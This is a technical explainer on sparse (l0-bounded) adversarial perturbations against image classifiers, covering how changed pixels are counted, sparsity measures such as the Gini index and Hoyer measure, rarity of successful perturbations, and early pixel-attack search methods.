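# Sparsity of adversarial perturbations as a measure of model robustness

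## What is a sparse adversarial perturbation, and why count the changed inputs?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input intended to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. A perturbation is sparse if it alters only a few elements of the input, such as a handful of pixels, and dense if it alters nearly all of them by a small amount. Researchers use the number of altered elements both to limit the attacker and to measure the model's robustness. The more elements an attacker has to change to cause an error, the more robust the model is, at least against this kind of attack.

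### Classifiers, margins and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three per pixel, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). Research in this field often uses three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels (784 pixels per image). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object at 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 per image). ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks commonly read at 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 per image).

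The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the network's answer is wrong when the margin is negative. An attack searches for a change to the input that makes the margin negative. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on pixel attacks, defines a successful attack this way.

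The input gradient can guide that search. It is the derivative of the margin, or of the loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce), with respect to each input number, so it measures how fast the margin or loss would change if that number changed slightly. Training normally uses gradients to adjust the network's parameters, but an attacker can use them to adjust the input instead, as *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) explained. Computing the gradient directly requires knowing the network's parameters, and an attack with that knowledge is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers.

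The main defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the inputs during training and trains the model to label the attacked versions correctly. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) judged this to be one of the few defences that later attacks had not easily broken.

### Four ways to measure a change

Let δ stand for the perturbation, with one number for each element of the input. The usual measures of its size come from one formula, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out for attacks on images:

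‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the l1 norm, the total amount of change. With p = 2, it is the l2 norm, the straight-line distance between the two images. As p grows without limit, it becomes the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single element. The l0 count is the number of elements that change and, unlike these norms, does not depend on how much each one changes.

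The four-element perturbation (0.9, 0, −0.1, 0) has an l0 count of 2, an l1 norm of 1.0, an l2 norm of about 0.906 and an l-infinity norm of 0.9. Halving every change halves the three norms but leaves the count at 2. The l0 count is therefore not a true norm, though many papers call it one, because a norm must scale in proportion to the perturbation. The formula for the norms also breaks down at p = 0, because it contains the exponent 1/p. The count is still a valid distance, since it is zero only for identical inputs, and the count between two inputs is never larger than the sum of their counts to a third input.

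Halving a perturbation leaves the count unchanged, and so does multiplying each element by a different positive factor. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) uses this property to rescale data without affecting the best achievable error under attack. It also means that a tiny change to a pixel counts the same as turning it from black to white. An attacker limited only in the number of pixels has no reason to keep the change to each one small, so sparse perturbations tend to be large where they fall. An l-infinity limit instead allows the attacker to change every pixel by the maximum permitted amount, and the result is a dense perturbation.

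The l1 norm lies in between. It tends to produce sparse changes, but *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) points out that a limit on the total change does not determine how an attacker spreads it, and that measures such as effective support (a soft count of the elements that carry the change) describe the spread.

In a colour image, one can count changed pixels or changed channels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels changes, and Croce and Hein's definition uses the same rule. Counting channels separately would give one to three times as many changes for the same image, so a count is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. The counts below are in pixels unless channels are specified.

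### Minimum counts and fixed budgets

Researchers use the l0 count to measure a model's robustness in two ways. One is to find the minimum count, which is the smallest number of changed elements that makes the model err on a given input. Croce and Hein state this as the optimisation problem of finding, among all valid images that the model labels differently from the original, the one that differs in the fewest pixels. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the "maximum safe radius", the largest number of pixels that can be changed without altering the model's label, whichever pixels are chosen and whatever their new values. This radius is one less than the minimum count, and the paper averages it over a test set to get a single figure for the model.

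Ruan and colleagues prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. Checking every possibility is impractical because there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 pixels out of 1,024, even before choosing their colours. In practice, researchers run an attack and report how many pixels it changed. If the attack succeeds with 12 pixels, the true minimum is 12 or lower. Establishing a lower limit requires a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

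The other test sets a pixel budget k in advance, and the attacker may change at most k pixels, each to any valid value. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes this as letting the attacker move to any point in the l0 ball of radius k around the input. The test measures robust accuracy, which is the share of all test inputs that the model labels correctly both before and during the attack. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), for example, reports it on the whole CIFAR-10 test set at a budget of 20 pixels, about 2% of each image. The current standard attack for this test is sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two gradient-based attacks and one random search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that sparse-AutoAttack reduces the robust accuracy of a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 to 5.7% at five pixels and 0.1% at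 ten.

The exact minimum counts for all inputs would give robust accuracy at every budget k, which is the share of inputs that the model gets right and whose minimum exceeds k. Robust accuracy at one budget does not give the minimum counts, because at k = 20 an input that can be misclassified by changing two pixels and one that needs nineteen changes both count as failures. Minimum-count and fixed-budget attacks also search differently, though they can be adapted. *σ-zero* (2024) presents a minimum-count attack and compares it with fixed-budget attacks by stopping each search once it finds a perturbation below the budget.

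Some papers, such as *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), report an attack's success rate among only the inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Subtracting this rate from 100% doesn't generally give the model's robust accuracy, which is measured over all inputs. If a model is 80% accurate and an attack breaks half of its correct answers, the success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 40%.

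### A worked example: two linear models

An example with two linear models shows why someone who knows a model's l-infinity robustness might still want to count the changed inputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its input gradient is its list of weights at every point. Each model has six inputs. Model A has weights (2, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and Model B has six weights of 1. Both start with a margin of 2.9, and each input may move by at most 1, in whichever direction lowers the margin.

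Suppose first that the attacker moves every input by the same amount ε. The margin drops by ε times the sum of the weights. That sum is 6 for both models, so both fail once ε passes 2.9 / 6, or about 0.483, and they are equally robust by the l-infinity measure.

Now suppose the attacker wants to change as few inputs as possible. The best strategy is to move the input with the largest weight as far as allowed, then do the same with the next largest. The linear step of the SparseFool attack (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) works this way. In model A, the first change reduces the margin by 2, to 0.9, and the second reduces it by another 2, so two changes are enough. In model B, each change reduces the margin by only 1, so it is still 0.9 after two changes and the attacker needs a third.

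For the l2 norm, the smallest successful perturbation changes each input in proportion to its weight, and the distance is the margin divided by the l2 norm of the weights, which is 3 for model A and √6 (about 2.449) for model B. For the l1 norm, the attacker again starts with the largest weights but stops as soon as the margin reaches zero.

| Smallest change that brings the margin to zero or below | Model A | Model B |
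|---|---|---|
| l-infinity (largest single change) | 0.483 | 0.483 |
| l2 (straight-line distance) | 0.967 | 1.184 |
| l1 (total change) | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| l0 (number of changed inputs) | 2 | 3 |

The l-infinity and l2 rows are cases of a general rule for linear classifiers, in which the effect of an attack depends on the dual norm of the weights. The dual of l-infinity is l1, and the dual of l2 is l2. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses this rule in its analysis. The l0 row has no such formula and, unlike the other two, depends on the limit of 1 on each input. Without that limit, a large enough change to a single input defeats either model, so the minimum number of changed inputs always depends on how much each input is allowed to change.

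So two models can be equally robust to a dense attack but not to a sparse one. A test with a fixed budget of k changed inputs would show the difference only at k = 2, where A fails and B does not, because neither model fails at k = 1 and both fail at k = 3.

The two kinds of limit can also rank real networks differently. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, attacked two networks on 100 random CIFAR-10 images with the same evolutionary search, limiting either the number of pixels changed or the change to each value. When the search could alter ten pixels freely, it fooled ResNet, a standard design, on 85% of the images and CapsNet, a less common one, on 41%. When it could alter every value by up to 10 steps, it fooled ResNet on 83% and CapsNet on 97%. CapsNet therefore looks more robust than ResNet on the first test and less robust on the second. However, part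 of any such gap can come from the search rather than the network, since a second search method fooled CapsNet on only 23% of the images under the same limit on each value.

### Where counting came from

The first well-known sparse attack on neural networks is the saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, which appeared in 2015 and was presented at a conference in 2016. It uses derivatives of the network's outputs to rank pixels by how much changing them would push the network toward a chosen wrong label, changes the highest-ranked ones, and repeats. Against a digit classifier trained on MNIST, it produced the chosen label in 97.10% of attempts, and successful attacks changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The researchers counted pixels partly because they were also thinking of other inputs, such as malicious programs. An attacker cannot freely change every byte of a program, so a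 method that changes few elements should carry over more easily.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, then reduced the number of changed pixels to one. They fooled three networks on between 22.6% and 35.2% of CIFAR-10 test images, and AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, on 16.04%. (The 68.36% in the paper's abstract comes from a Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 whose images already include blurring, clipping and stray bad pixels.) They gave two main reasons for restricting the attack to one pixel. First, a dense attack with a small size limit explores a small ball around the image, whereas a one-pixel attack explores a few straight lines through the image, far out from it, and so tests a different part of the model's behaviour. Second, limiting the number of changed pixels seemed a direct way to keep an attack from being noticed.

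Others justify counting changed pixels by pointing to physical faults. Croce and Hein argue that an l0 attack tests how a model is affected by failed pixels, or by a large local change such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. They think a slight change to every pixel at once would hardly occur in practice. Modas and colleagues mention raindrops reflecting the sun on a stop sign. The argument works better for dead pixels than for stickers. A model that withstands every change of k pixels also withstands every sticker of k pixels, because an l0 attack may place its pixels anywhere. That is a strong guarantee, but a sticker covering just 1% of an ImageNet picture covers about 500 pixels, and current tests on ImageNet use budgets of 20 to 100.

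### What people notice

The last argument for counting changed pixels is that people can still recognize an image when only a few are altered. In a study by Papernot and colleagues, 349 participants recruited online looked at MNIST digits and said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They named the right digit 95.3% of the time on unaltered images, 90% on attacked images with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed (112 of 784), and 71% on attacked images above that threshold. The typical attack changed about 4% of the pixels, so nearly all the attacked images fell below the threshold.

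People have sometimes concluded more from the study than it supports. It tested whether participants could read the digit, not whether they noticed that the image had been altered. Their performance also depended on the size of each change. When the researchers altered pixels by no more than 70% of the full range, participants did as well as on clean images. Ruan and colleagues cite the study in favour of the l0 count and convert its threshold to 146 pixels for CIFAR-10, but participants saw only digits, not CIFAR-10 photographs.

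A later experiment shows that changing only a few pixels can still change what a picture means to people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 201 people to label versions of 75 MNIST digits. One group saw the originals and was right 95% of the time. Another saw the results of the saliency-map attack, which changed 4.90% of the pixels on average, and was right 97% of the time. The third group saw digits that a member of the team had edited by hand, trying to mislead both people and the network with as few pixels as possible. Those edits changed 4.48% of the pixels, and people were right only 3% of the time, though they were almost as confident as the other groups. So people tolerate the pixel changes that attacks on networks happen to choose, but not every change of that size. This is also a problem for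 the fixed-budget test. If changing 35 pixels turns a 4 into a 9, a model that answers "9" gives the same answer a person would, but robust accuracy at a large enough budget would still count that answer as an error. The l0 part of the experiment used only digits, whose meaning depends on a few strokes, so it does not show how often this happens in photographs.

A perturbation that changes few pixels can still be easy to see. If an attack has no limit on the size of each change, the changed pixels usually have colours quite unlike their surroundings. Croce and Hein show an example in which only 0.04% of the pixels differ, yet they are immediately noticeable. This hardly matters if the count represents sensor faults, since a dead pixel does its damage whether or not anyone sees it. It matters a good deal if a low count is supposed to mean that the changes are hard to notice. When Croce and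 Hein tied each change to the variation already present around the pixel, the attack was very hard to see, but in their example it altered 2.7% of the pixels, nearly seventy times as many. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) found the same trade-off on a smaller scale, reporting that five pixels, each shifted by about 19 intensity levels per channel, can look as good as one pixel shifted without limit, or better.

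## How is sparsity measured, and what else is called sparsity?

The l0 count does not depend on the size of each change, so it can be misleading when a perturbation combines a few large changes with many tiny ones. For example, a perturbation of a 32-by-32-pixel grey-scale image with intensities from 0 to 255 might change five pixels by 200 steps each and the other 1,019 by one step each. Its l0 count would be 1,024, the highest possible, although a person would see only five altered pixels.

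In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) consider the count unsuited to most practical uses for this reason, and useless when the data contain noise. They were writing about signals in general. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) apply the objection to adversarial perturbations. They argue that, since nobody can see the tiny changes, how the perturbation is distributed is more informative than how many elements it changes.

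Tiny changes can still affect the model's output. In the example above, the one-step changes add up to 1,019 steps and the five large ones to 1,000. If every change pushed the margin the same way, a linear model with equal weights would respond slightly more to the invisible one-step changes than to the large ones, so deleting the invisible changes might undo the attack. The objection also hardly applies to attacks that minimise the l0 count directly, because these don't change most elements at all.

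### Pixels, channels and groups

The unit of counting also matters in fixed-budget tests. *Sparse-RS* (2020), which presents a random-search attack, treats a limit on changed pixels and a limit on changed colour channels as separate tests whose results are not directly comparable. For the channel limit, it handles a colour image as a grey-scale image with three times as many pixels.

Each changed pixel has one to three changed channels, so a model's true robust accuracy at k pixels is at most its true robust accuracy at k channels and at least that at 3k channels, though this range can be wide.

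Percentages also depend on whether pixels or channel values are counted. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) includes an "L0" test that randomly swaps values in the image, handling red, green and blue separately, and reports that one model overtook another once about 11% of the values had been swapped. If those values are scattered at random, about 30% of the pixels have at least one altered channel (1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.295).

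Sparsity can also mean changing few groups of neighbouring pixels. Duhme and colleagues mention an attack called ATOS, which produces such group-sparse perturbations. An attack that recolours a block of three by three pixels changes one group, nine pixels and up to 27 channel values. If the nine pixels were scattered across the image, they could count as nine groups.

### Formulas for concentration

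Several measures account for the size of each change. In the formulas below, δ is the perturbation and N is its number of elements.

The **thresholded count** is the closest to the l0 count. It ignores any change no larger than a chosen threshold τ:

thresholded count = number of elements with |δᵢ| > τ

The result can depend heavily on τ, so it helps to report several thresholds, as *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) does for input gradients. A hard threshold is also awkward for an attack that follows gradients, because a slight change to an element usually leaves the count the same, and the derivative is then zero. *σ-zero* replaces the l0 count with a smooth version:

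smooth count = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

An element that changes by √σ counts as half. Much larger changes count as almost one and much smaller ones as almost zero, so √σ acts as a soft threshold. As σ shrinks toward zero, the sum approaches the l0 count.

**Effective support** needs no threshold. Shirian and colleagues use it to describe perturbations, and it is also known as the participation ratio:

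effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

If m elements change by the same amount a and the rest don't change, the l1 norm is ma and the squared l2 norm is ma², so the effective support is m. When the changes are unequal, the effective support is lower than the number of changed elements. Shirian and colleagues treat each colour channel as a separate element, so an equal change to all three channels of one pixel has an effective support of 3.

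**Top-q mass** is the share of the total change that falls on the largest changes:

top-q mass = (sum of the ⌈qN⌉ largest |δᵢ|) / ‖δ‖₁

Here ⌈qN⌉ is qN rounded up to a whole number. With q = 0.01, the measure is the share in the most heavily altered 1% of elements. Shirian and colleagues report the measure at 1% and 5%.

The **Hoyer measure** rescales the ratio of the l1 and l2 norms so that it runs from 0, when all elements change equally, to 1, when only one element changes:

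Hoyer = (√N − ‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1)

The ratio in this formula is the square root of the effective support, so for images of the same size, the Hoyer measure and effective support always rank perturbations by concentration in the same order.

The **Gini index** comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the absolute changes from smallest to largest and call them c₁ to c_N. Then

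Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ / ‖δ‖₁) · (N − k + ½) / N

The Gini index can also be read from a graph of the cumulative share of the total change against the share of elements, starting with the smallest changes. Equal changes give a straight diagonal line, and the index is twice the area between that line and the actual curve.

### A four-element example

The table applies these measures to three perturbations that have the same total change of 1 but distribute it differently.

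| Measure | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 count | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Thresholded count, τ = 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Effective support | 1 | 1.92 | 4 |
| Top-25% mass | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Hoyer measure | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

For the middle perturbation, the l1 norm is 1 and the squared l2 norm is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. The effective support is then 1 / 0.52, or about 1.92, and the Hoyer measure is 2 − √1.92, or about 0.61. The l0 count is 4 for both the middle and the right-hand perturbation. Every other measure differs between them, except that the thresholded count is also 4 for both if the threshold is too low, as it is at τ = 0.05.

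The Gini index of a perturbation with N values is at most 1 − 1/N, which it reaches when only one value is nonzero. The maximum is therefore 0.75 for four values and 0.9997 for the 3,072 channel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

These measures can give very different results. The perturbation described at the start, with five large changes and 1,019 tiny ones, looks highly concentrated by its effective support of about 20 and its Hoyer measure of 0.89, but its Gini index is only 0.49. The Hoyer measure uses the l2 norm, which squares each change, so the five large changes dominate it. The Gini index depends on how the total change is distributed, and half of that total is spread evenly across more than 99% of the pixels. A claim that one perturbation is "sparser" than another is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

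### What a good measure should do

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures using six criteria. Four go back to work on income inequality that the economist Hugh Dalton published in 1920, which explains some of the names. Applied to perturbations, they are:

- Robin Hood: moving some change from a heavily altered element to a less altered one, without reversing their order, makes the perturbation less sparse.
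- Scaling: multiplying every change by the same factor makes no difference.
- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every change makes the perturbation less sparse, unless all the changes were already equal.
- Cloning: joining the perturbation to an exact copy of itself makes no difference.
- Bill Gates: once one element's change is large enough, making it even larger makes the perturbation sparser.
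- Babies: adding elements that do not change makes the perturbation sparser.

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of unchanged elements | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Number of elements at or below a threshold | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| l2 norm divided by l1 norm | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer measure | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
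| Gini index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table follows Hurley and Rickard except in one cell. They list the ratio of the l2 norm to the l1 norm as failing Rising Tide, but this conflicts with their proof that the Hoyer measure passes. The criterion keeps the number of elements fixed, and in that case the Hoyer measure rises exactly when the ratio rises. For example, adding 0.5 to each element of (1, 3, 5) lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires.

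Hurley and Rickard's version of the l0 measure counts unchanged elements, whereas researchers who study attacks count changed ones. The count of changed elements also fails the Babies criterion, because adding an unchanged pixel does not affect it, so Scaling is the only criterion it passes.

Effective support is the inverse square of the ratio in the third row, so it passes and fails the same criteria. Failing Cloning is reasonable for a measure meant to count elements, since two copies of a perturbation alter twice as many. Dividing effective support by N gives a share, which passes all six criteria. Hurley and Rickard did not examine top-q mass. It passes Scaling and Rising Tide but fails Robin Hood, because moving change between two elements in the top group does not alter the group's share.

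Among the fifteen measures, only the Gini index meets all six criteria, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) describes a family of measures that also meet all six and proves that the Gini index belongs to it. The Hoyer measure fails only the cloning criterion, which matters little for most attack research. Cloning compares perturbations with different numbers of elements, so it does not come up when all the images have the same size. Duhme and colleagues chose the Gini index and the Hoyer measure for this reason.

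A sparsity measure can meet the criteria without measuring robustness. Because the Gini index satisfies Scaling, it is the same for a perturbation that turns one pixel from black to white as for one that changes that pixel by a single step, though a model that fails only under the larger change is clearly more robust. Shuffling the changes around the image also leaves all the measures the same, so they cannot distinguish a compact patch from scattered dots. They describe how an attack distributed its change, but comparing models also requires knowing how much change the attack needed.

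### "Adversarial sparsity": how rare successful perturbations are

Robustness research also uses the word "sparsity" for things unrelated to the shape of a perturbation. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), for instance, the sparse model is a network with 80% of its weights removed during training. A more confusing case is "adversarial sparsity", which Olivier and Raj introduced in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (2023). It measures how hard it is to find an error when searching only part of the allowed perturbations, so "rarity of successful perturbations" would be a clearer name.

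Sparsity is meant to capture information that robust accuracy misses. Under robust accuracy, an input counts as a failure if the attack finds even one successful perturbation. A defence could therefore remove 99% of the successful perturbations around every input and still leave the model's robust accuracy at 0%, the same as with no defence.

Drawing perturbations at random and counting how many succeed would not solve this, because successful ones are far too rare within an l2 ball for random draws to find. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines a related measure, probabilistic robustness, as the probability that a randomly drawn perturbation fails to fool the model. This reflects robustness to chance disturbances more than to an attacker. Olivier and Raj keep the attacker but restrict where it may search. The larger the region it needs to find a successful perturbation, the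 rarer such perturbations are.

The definition covers only perturbations that use the whole budget ε, since strong attacks nearly always do. For the l2 norm, these form a sphere around the image. Given a random direction, the attacker may use only perturbations within an angle α of it. The input's rarity is the smallest α at which an attack can succeed, averaged over random directions. It is in radians, between 0 and π.

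For the l-infinity norm, every element moves up or down by exactly ε, which gives 2ⁿ possible perturbations for an image with n elements. The test starts with one of these chosen at random and puts the elements in random order. The attacker chooses the direction of the first m elements, and the rest keep their random directions. The rarity is the smallest m that allows a success, again averaged over random choices. A value of 57 means that the attacker needed to control 57 elements on average, while all the rest also moved by ε. The value is not an l0 count, because every perturbation in this test is dense.

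Olivier and Raj estimated these quantities by modifying projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly takes a step to raise the loss and then moves the result back into the allowed set. Their version also enforces the extra restriction after each step. In the l-infinity case, it resets the elements outside the attacker's control to their random directions. In the l2 case, it pulls the perturbation back to within the angle α.

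A binary search then finds the smallest region in which the attack succeeds. For the l2 norm, the search starts with the range from 0 to π and runs the attack at the midpoint. If the attack succeeds, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the range, and if it fails, the new lower end. With ten steps, 20 attack iterations per step and 100 random directions, one CIFAR-10 image takes a few seconds on one graphics card. A failed attack does not prove that the region contains no successful perturbation, so weak attacks make successful perturbations look rarer than they are.

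### What the number says about how many perturbations succeed

A simple case links the l-infinity version to the actual number of successful perturbations. Suppose k of the 2ⁿ perturbations succeed, and that they are independent, uniformly random draws from the whole set. When the attacker controls m elements, it can reach 2ᵐ perturbations, which contain on average k × 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ successful ones. That average reaches 1 when

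m = n − log₂ k

Olivier and Raj prove that the expected rarity lies between a quarter of this value and this value plus about 1.6. They conclude that rarity tends to vary like n − log₂ k.

The logarithm makes the scale quite insensitive. Halving the number of successful perturbations adds only 1, so the imagined defence that removes 99% of them would add about 6.6 on a scale that goes up to 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

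The assumption of uniform draws matters even more, as a counterexample from Olivier and Raj shows. In it, a perturbation succeeds whenever it raises one particular element, so half of all perturbations succeed and the formula gives a rarity of 1. But half the time the random starting point lowers that element, and the attacker must go through about n/2 elements on average before reaching it in the random order. The expected rarity is therefore about n/4, or 768 for CIFAR-10, higher than for any model they tested. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) describes the method as determining what proportion of the space is free of successful perturbations, but a rarity value gives that proportion only if the successful perturbations have no preferred direction.

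For a linear model, the l2 version gives almost no information beyond the ordinary minimum distance. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it barely changes the margin. Tilting a random perturbation of length ε by an angle α toward the most harmful direction therefore moves the image about ε sin α in that direction. If the nearest error is at distance d, the attack first succeeds when α is about arcsin(d/ε). Two linear models with the same d therefore have nearly the same rarity, and any extra information about real networks must come from the curvature of their decision boundaries.

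### Results on CIFAR-10

Olivier and Raj used budgets of 0.5 for the l2 norm and 8/255 for the l-infinity norm. They averaged the results over the first 1,000 vulnerable test images, with 100 random directions for each image. The table gives some of their results. Where they used adversarial training, they trained a separate model for each norm.

| Model | Robust accuracy, l2 | Rarity, l2 (radians) | Robust accuracy, l-infinity | Rarity, l-infinity (free elements) |
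|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 56.8 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with a one-step attack | 62.1% | 0.559 | 40.08% | 229 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with a ten-step attack | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.19% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with outside data | 82.3% | 0.581 | 62.91% | 213 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training without outside data | 80.4% | 0.545 | 65.83% | 202 |

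All the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in the paper have rarities above 0.5 and 200. So adversarial training makes errors harder to find even on the images where it fails to prevent them. A smaller test on ImageNet with an l2 budget of 1.0 gave a similar result. An undefended ResNet-50 scored 0.194 and an adversarially trained one scored 0.415.

Rarity can also distinguish models when robust accuracy no longer can. At large l2 budgets, the undefended and the adversarially trained ResNet-18 both have robust accuracy at or near zero, but rarity is more than five times as high for the adversarially trained one.

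Olivier and Raj then tested defences that process the image before classification. Strong attacks had already broken these defences, and all of them had a robust accuracy of 0%. JPEG compression raised the l-infinity rarity from 56.8 to 80.9, and spatial smoothing, which blurs the image slightly, raised it to 77.7. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives smaller gains.) Feature squeezing, which coarsens the image's values, reached only 60.1 on its own, but combining it with smoothing gave 86.6. They conclude that JPEG compression and smoothing block some perturbations, and that the early success of these defences was not entirely due to attacks failing to follow the gradients.

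That conclusion holds only for the l-infinity norm. Under l2 attacks, no defence beat the undefended model's 0.180, and JPEG compression and smoothing lowered the figure to 0.161 and 0.147. They also reduced accuracy on clean images from 88% to 77.1% and 74%. The gain from feature squeezing alone is too small to be informative, because rarity varies so much between images. Its standard deviation is 52.8 for the undefended model, so an average over 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3.

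Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of its training images, also changed rarity without adversarial training. RICAP, which assembles each training image from pieces of several others, had the largest effect, raising rarity to 0.272 for l2 and 105 for l-infinity, while robust accuracy stayed at 0%. Random cropping and resizing gave 0.225 and 64.0. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, raised l-infinity rarity to 71.1 but lowered l2 rarity to 0.157. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, left l2 rarity almost the same at 0.185 and lowered l-infinity rarity to 50.8.

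### Scoring only the vulnerable inputs

Adversarially trained models with higher robust accuracy often have lower l-infinity rarity. The WideResNet trained without outside data has the highest l-infinity robust accuracy of all the models in the paper, 65.83%, and the lowest rarity of any adversarially trained model, 202. The ten-step ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of only 47.19% and a rarity of 277.

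A selection effect could explain this. Olivier and Raj average rarity only over images on which the attack can still succeed. Suppose a model is vulnerable on two images, with rarities of 300 and 100, for an average of 200. If better training makes the model fully robust on the first image and leaves the second unchanged, only the second image is counted and the average falls to 100, even though the model is no worse on either image.

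They suggest that improved training mostly secures the images that already had few successful perturbations. As some evidence for this, the rarity of successful perturbations for an image on the undefended network helped predict whether the adversarially trained network would classify that image correctly, though with a precision of only 67%.

One could instead give fully robust images the maximum rarity, which for the l-infinity norm is n, or 3,072 here. This would remove the perverse drop, but 3,072 is more than ten times the highest average in the table, so the new average would mostly reflect robust accuracy again. Because of the selection effect, rarity is easiest to interpret when two models are vulnerable on the same images, as with the undefended networks and the broken defences.

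In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) use the l-infinity version to evaluate a new loss function for fast adversarial training, which attacks each training image with a single gradient step. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and measured rarity at 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The new loss gave higher rarity at all four budgets for every training method they compared. They describe the metric as the average distance to the nearest successful perturbation, but they measure it from a random perturbation, not from the original image.

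With the FGSM-CKPT training method, using the new loss throughout training also raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 37.22% to 41.53%. If the newly robust images were the ones with the fewest successful perturbations, removing them from the average would have lowered rarity. Rarity still rose, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the same rise would be if robust accuracy had fallen.

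## How do attacks search for the fewest changes?

The minimum count and the robust accuracy at a fixed budget both depend on how well an attack searches for pixels to change. There are too many combinations to test them all, so attacks test only a tiny fraction. They differ mainly in how they choose pixels and whether they can later undo a choice.

### Why the exact problem is hard

For a linear model, as in the earlier worked example, finding the fewest changes is easy. The attacker starts with the input that can lower the margin most and works down from there. Each input can lower the margin by its weight times the distance it can move.

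In a neural network, the effect of one pixel can depend on the others. Suppose three pixels can each change by an amount between 0 and 1, and these amounts a, b and c determine the margin:

margin = 1 − 2ab − 0.4c

Changing pixel a or b alone doesn't affect the margin, while changing c alone lowers it to 0.6. An attacker who starts with the best single pixel therefore picks c, and then no second pixel lowers the margin any further. But changing a and b together lowers it to −1. The gradient at the starting point is zero for both a and b, so it can't be used to find this pair.

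To be sure of finding pairs or larger sets of pixels that fool the model only when changed together, an attacker would have to consider combinations of pixels. Ruan and colleagues proved that finding the fewest changes is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in time polynomial in the number of pixels could also be used to solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

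The set of allowed perturbations is also not convex, which makes gradient methods harder to use. If the limit is one pixel, an attacker may change the first pixel or the second, but the average of those two perturbations changes both. An attack therefore can't move in a straight line from one perturbation to the other without exceeding the limit.

Pixel changes may interact less in real networks than in the three-pixel example. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the effect of swapping one changed pixel for another with the sum of the effects of undoing the first change and making the second separately. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 on 17 models. This result covers only single swaps partway through a search, but it helps explain why attacks that replace a few pixels at a time can work.

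### Early attacks

The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, often called JSMA, greedily changes the pixels that look best at each step. Its original form considers pairs of pixels, and Modas and colleagues did not run it on ImageNet because each image has about 1.26 billion pairs. *Sparse-RS* describes a version that needs less computation. It finds the pixel whose channels have the largest total loss gradient, sets each of those channels to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign, and repeats until the budget runs out. Neither version restores a pixel if changing it later turns out to be useless.

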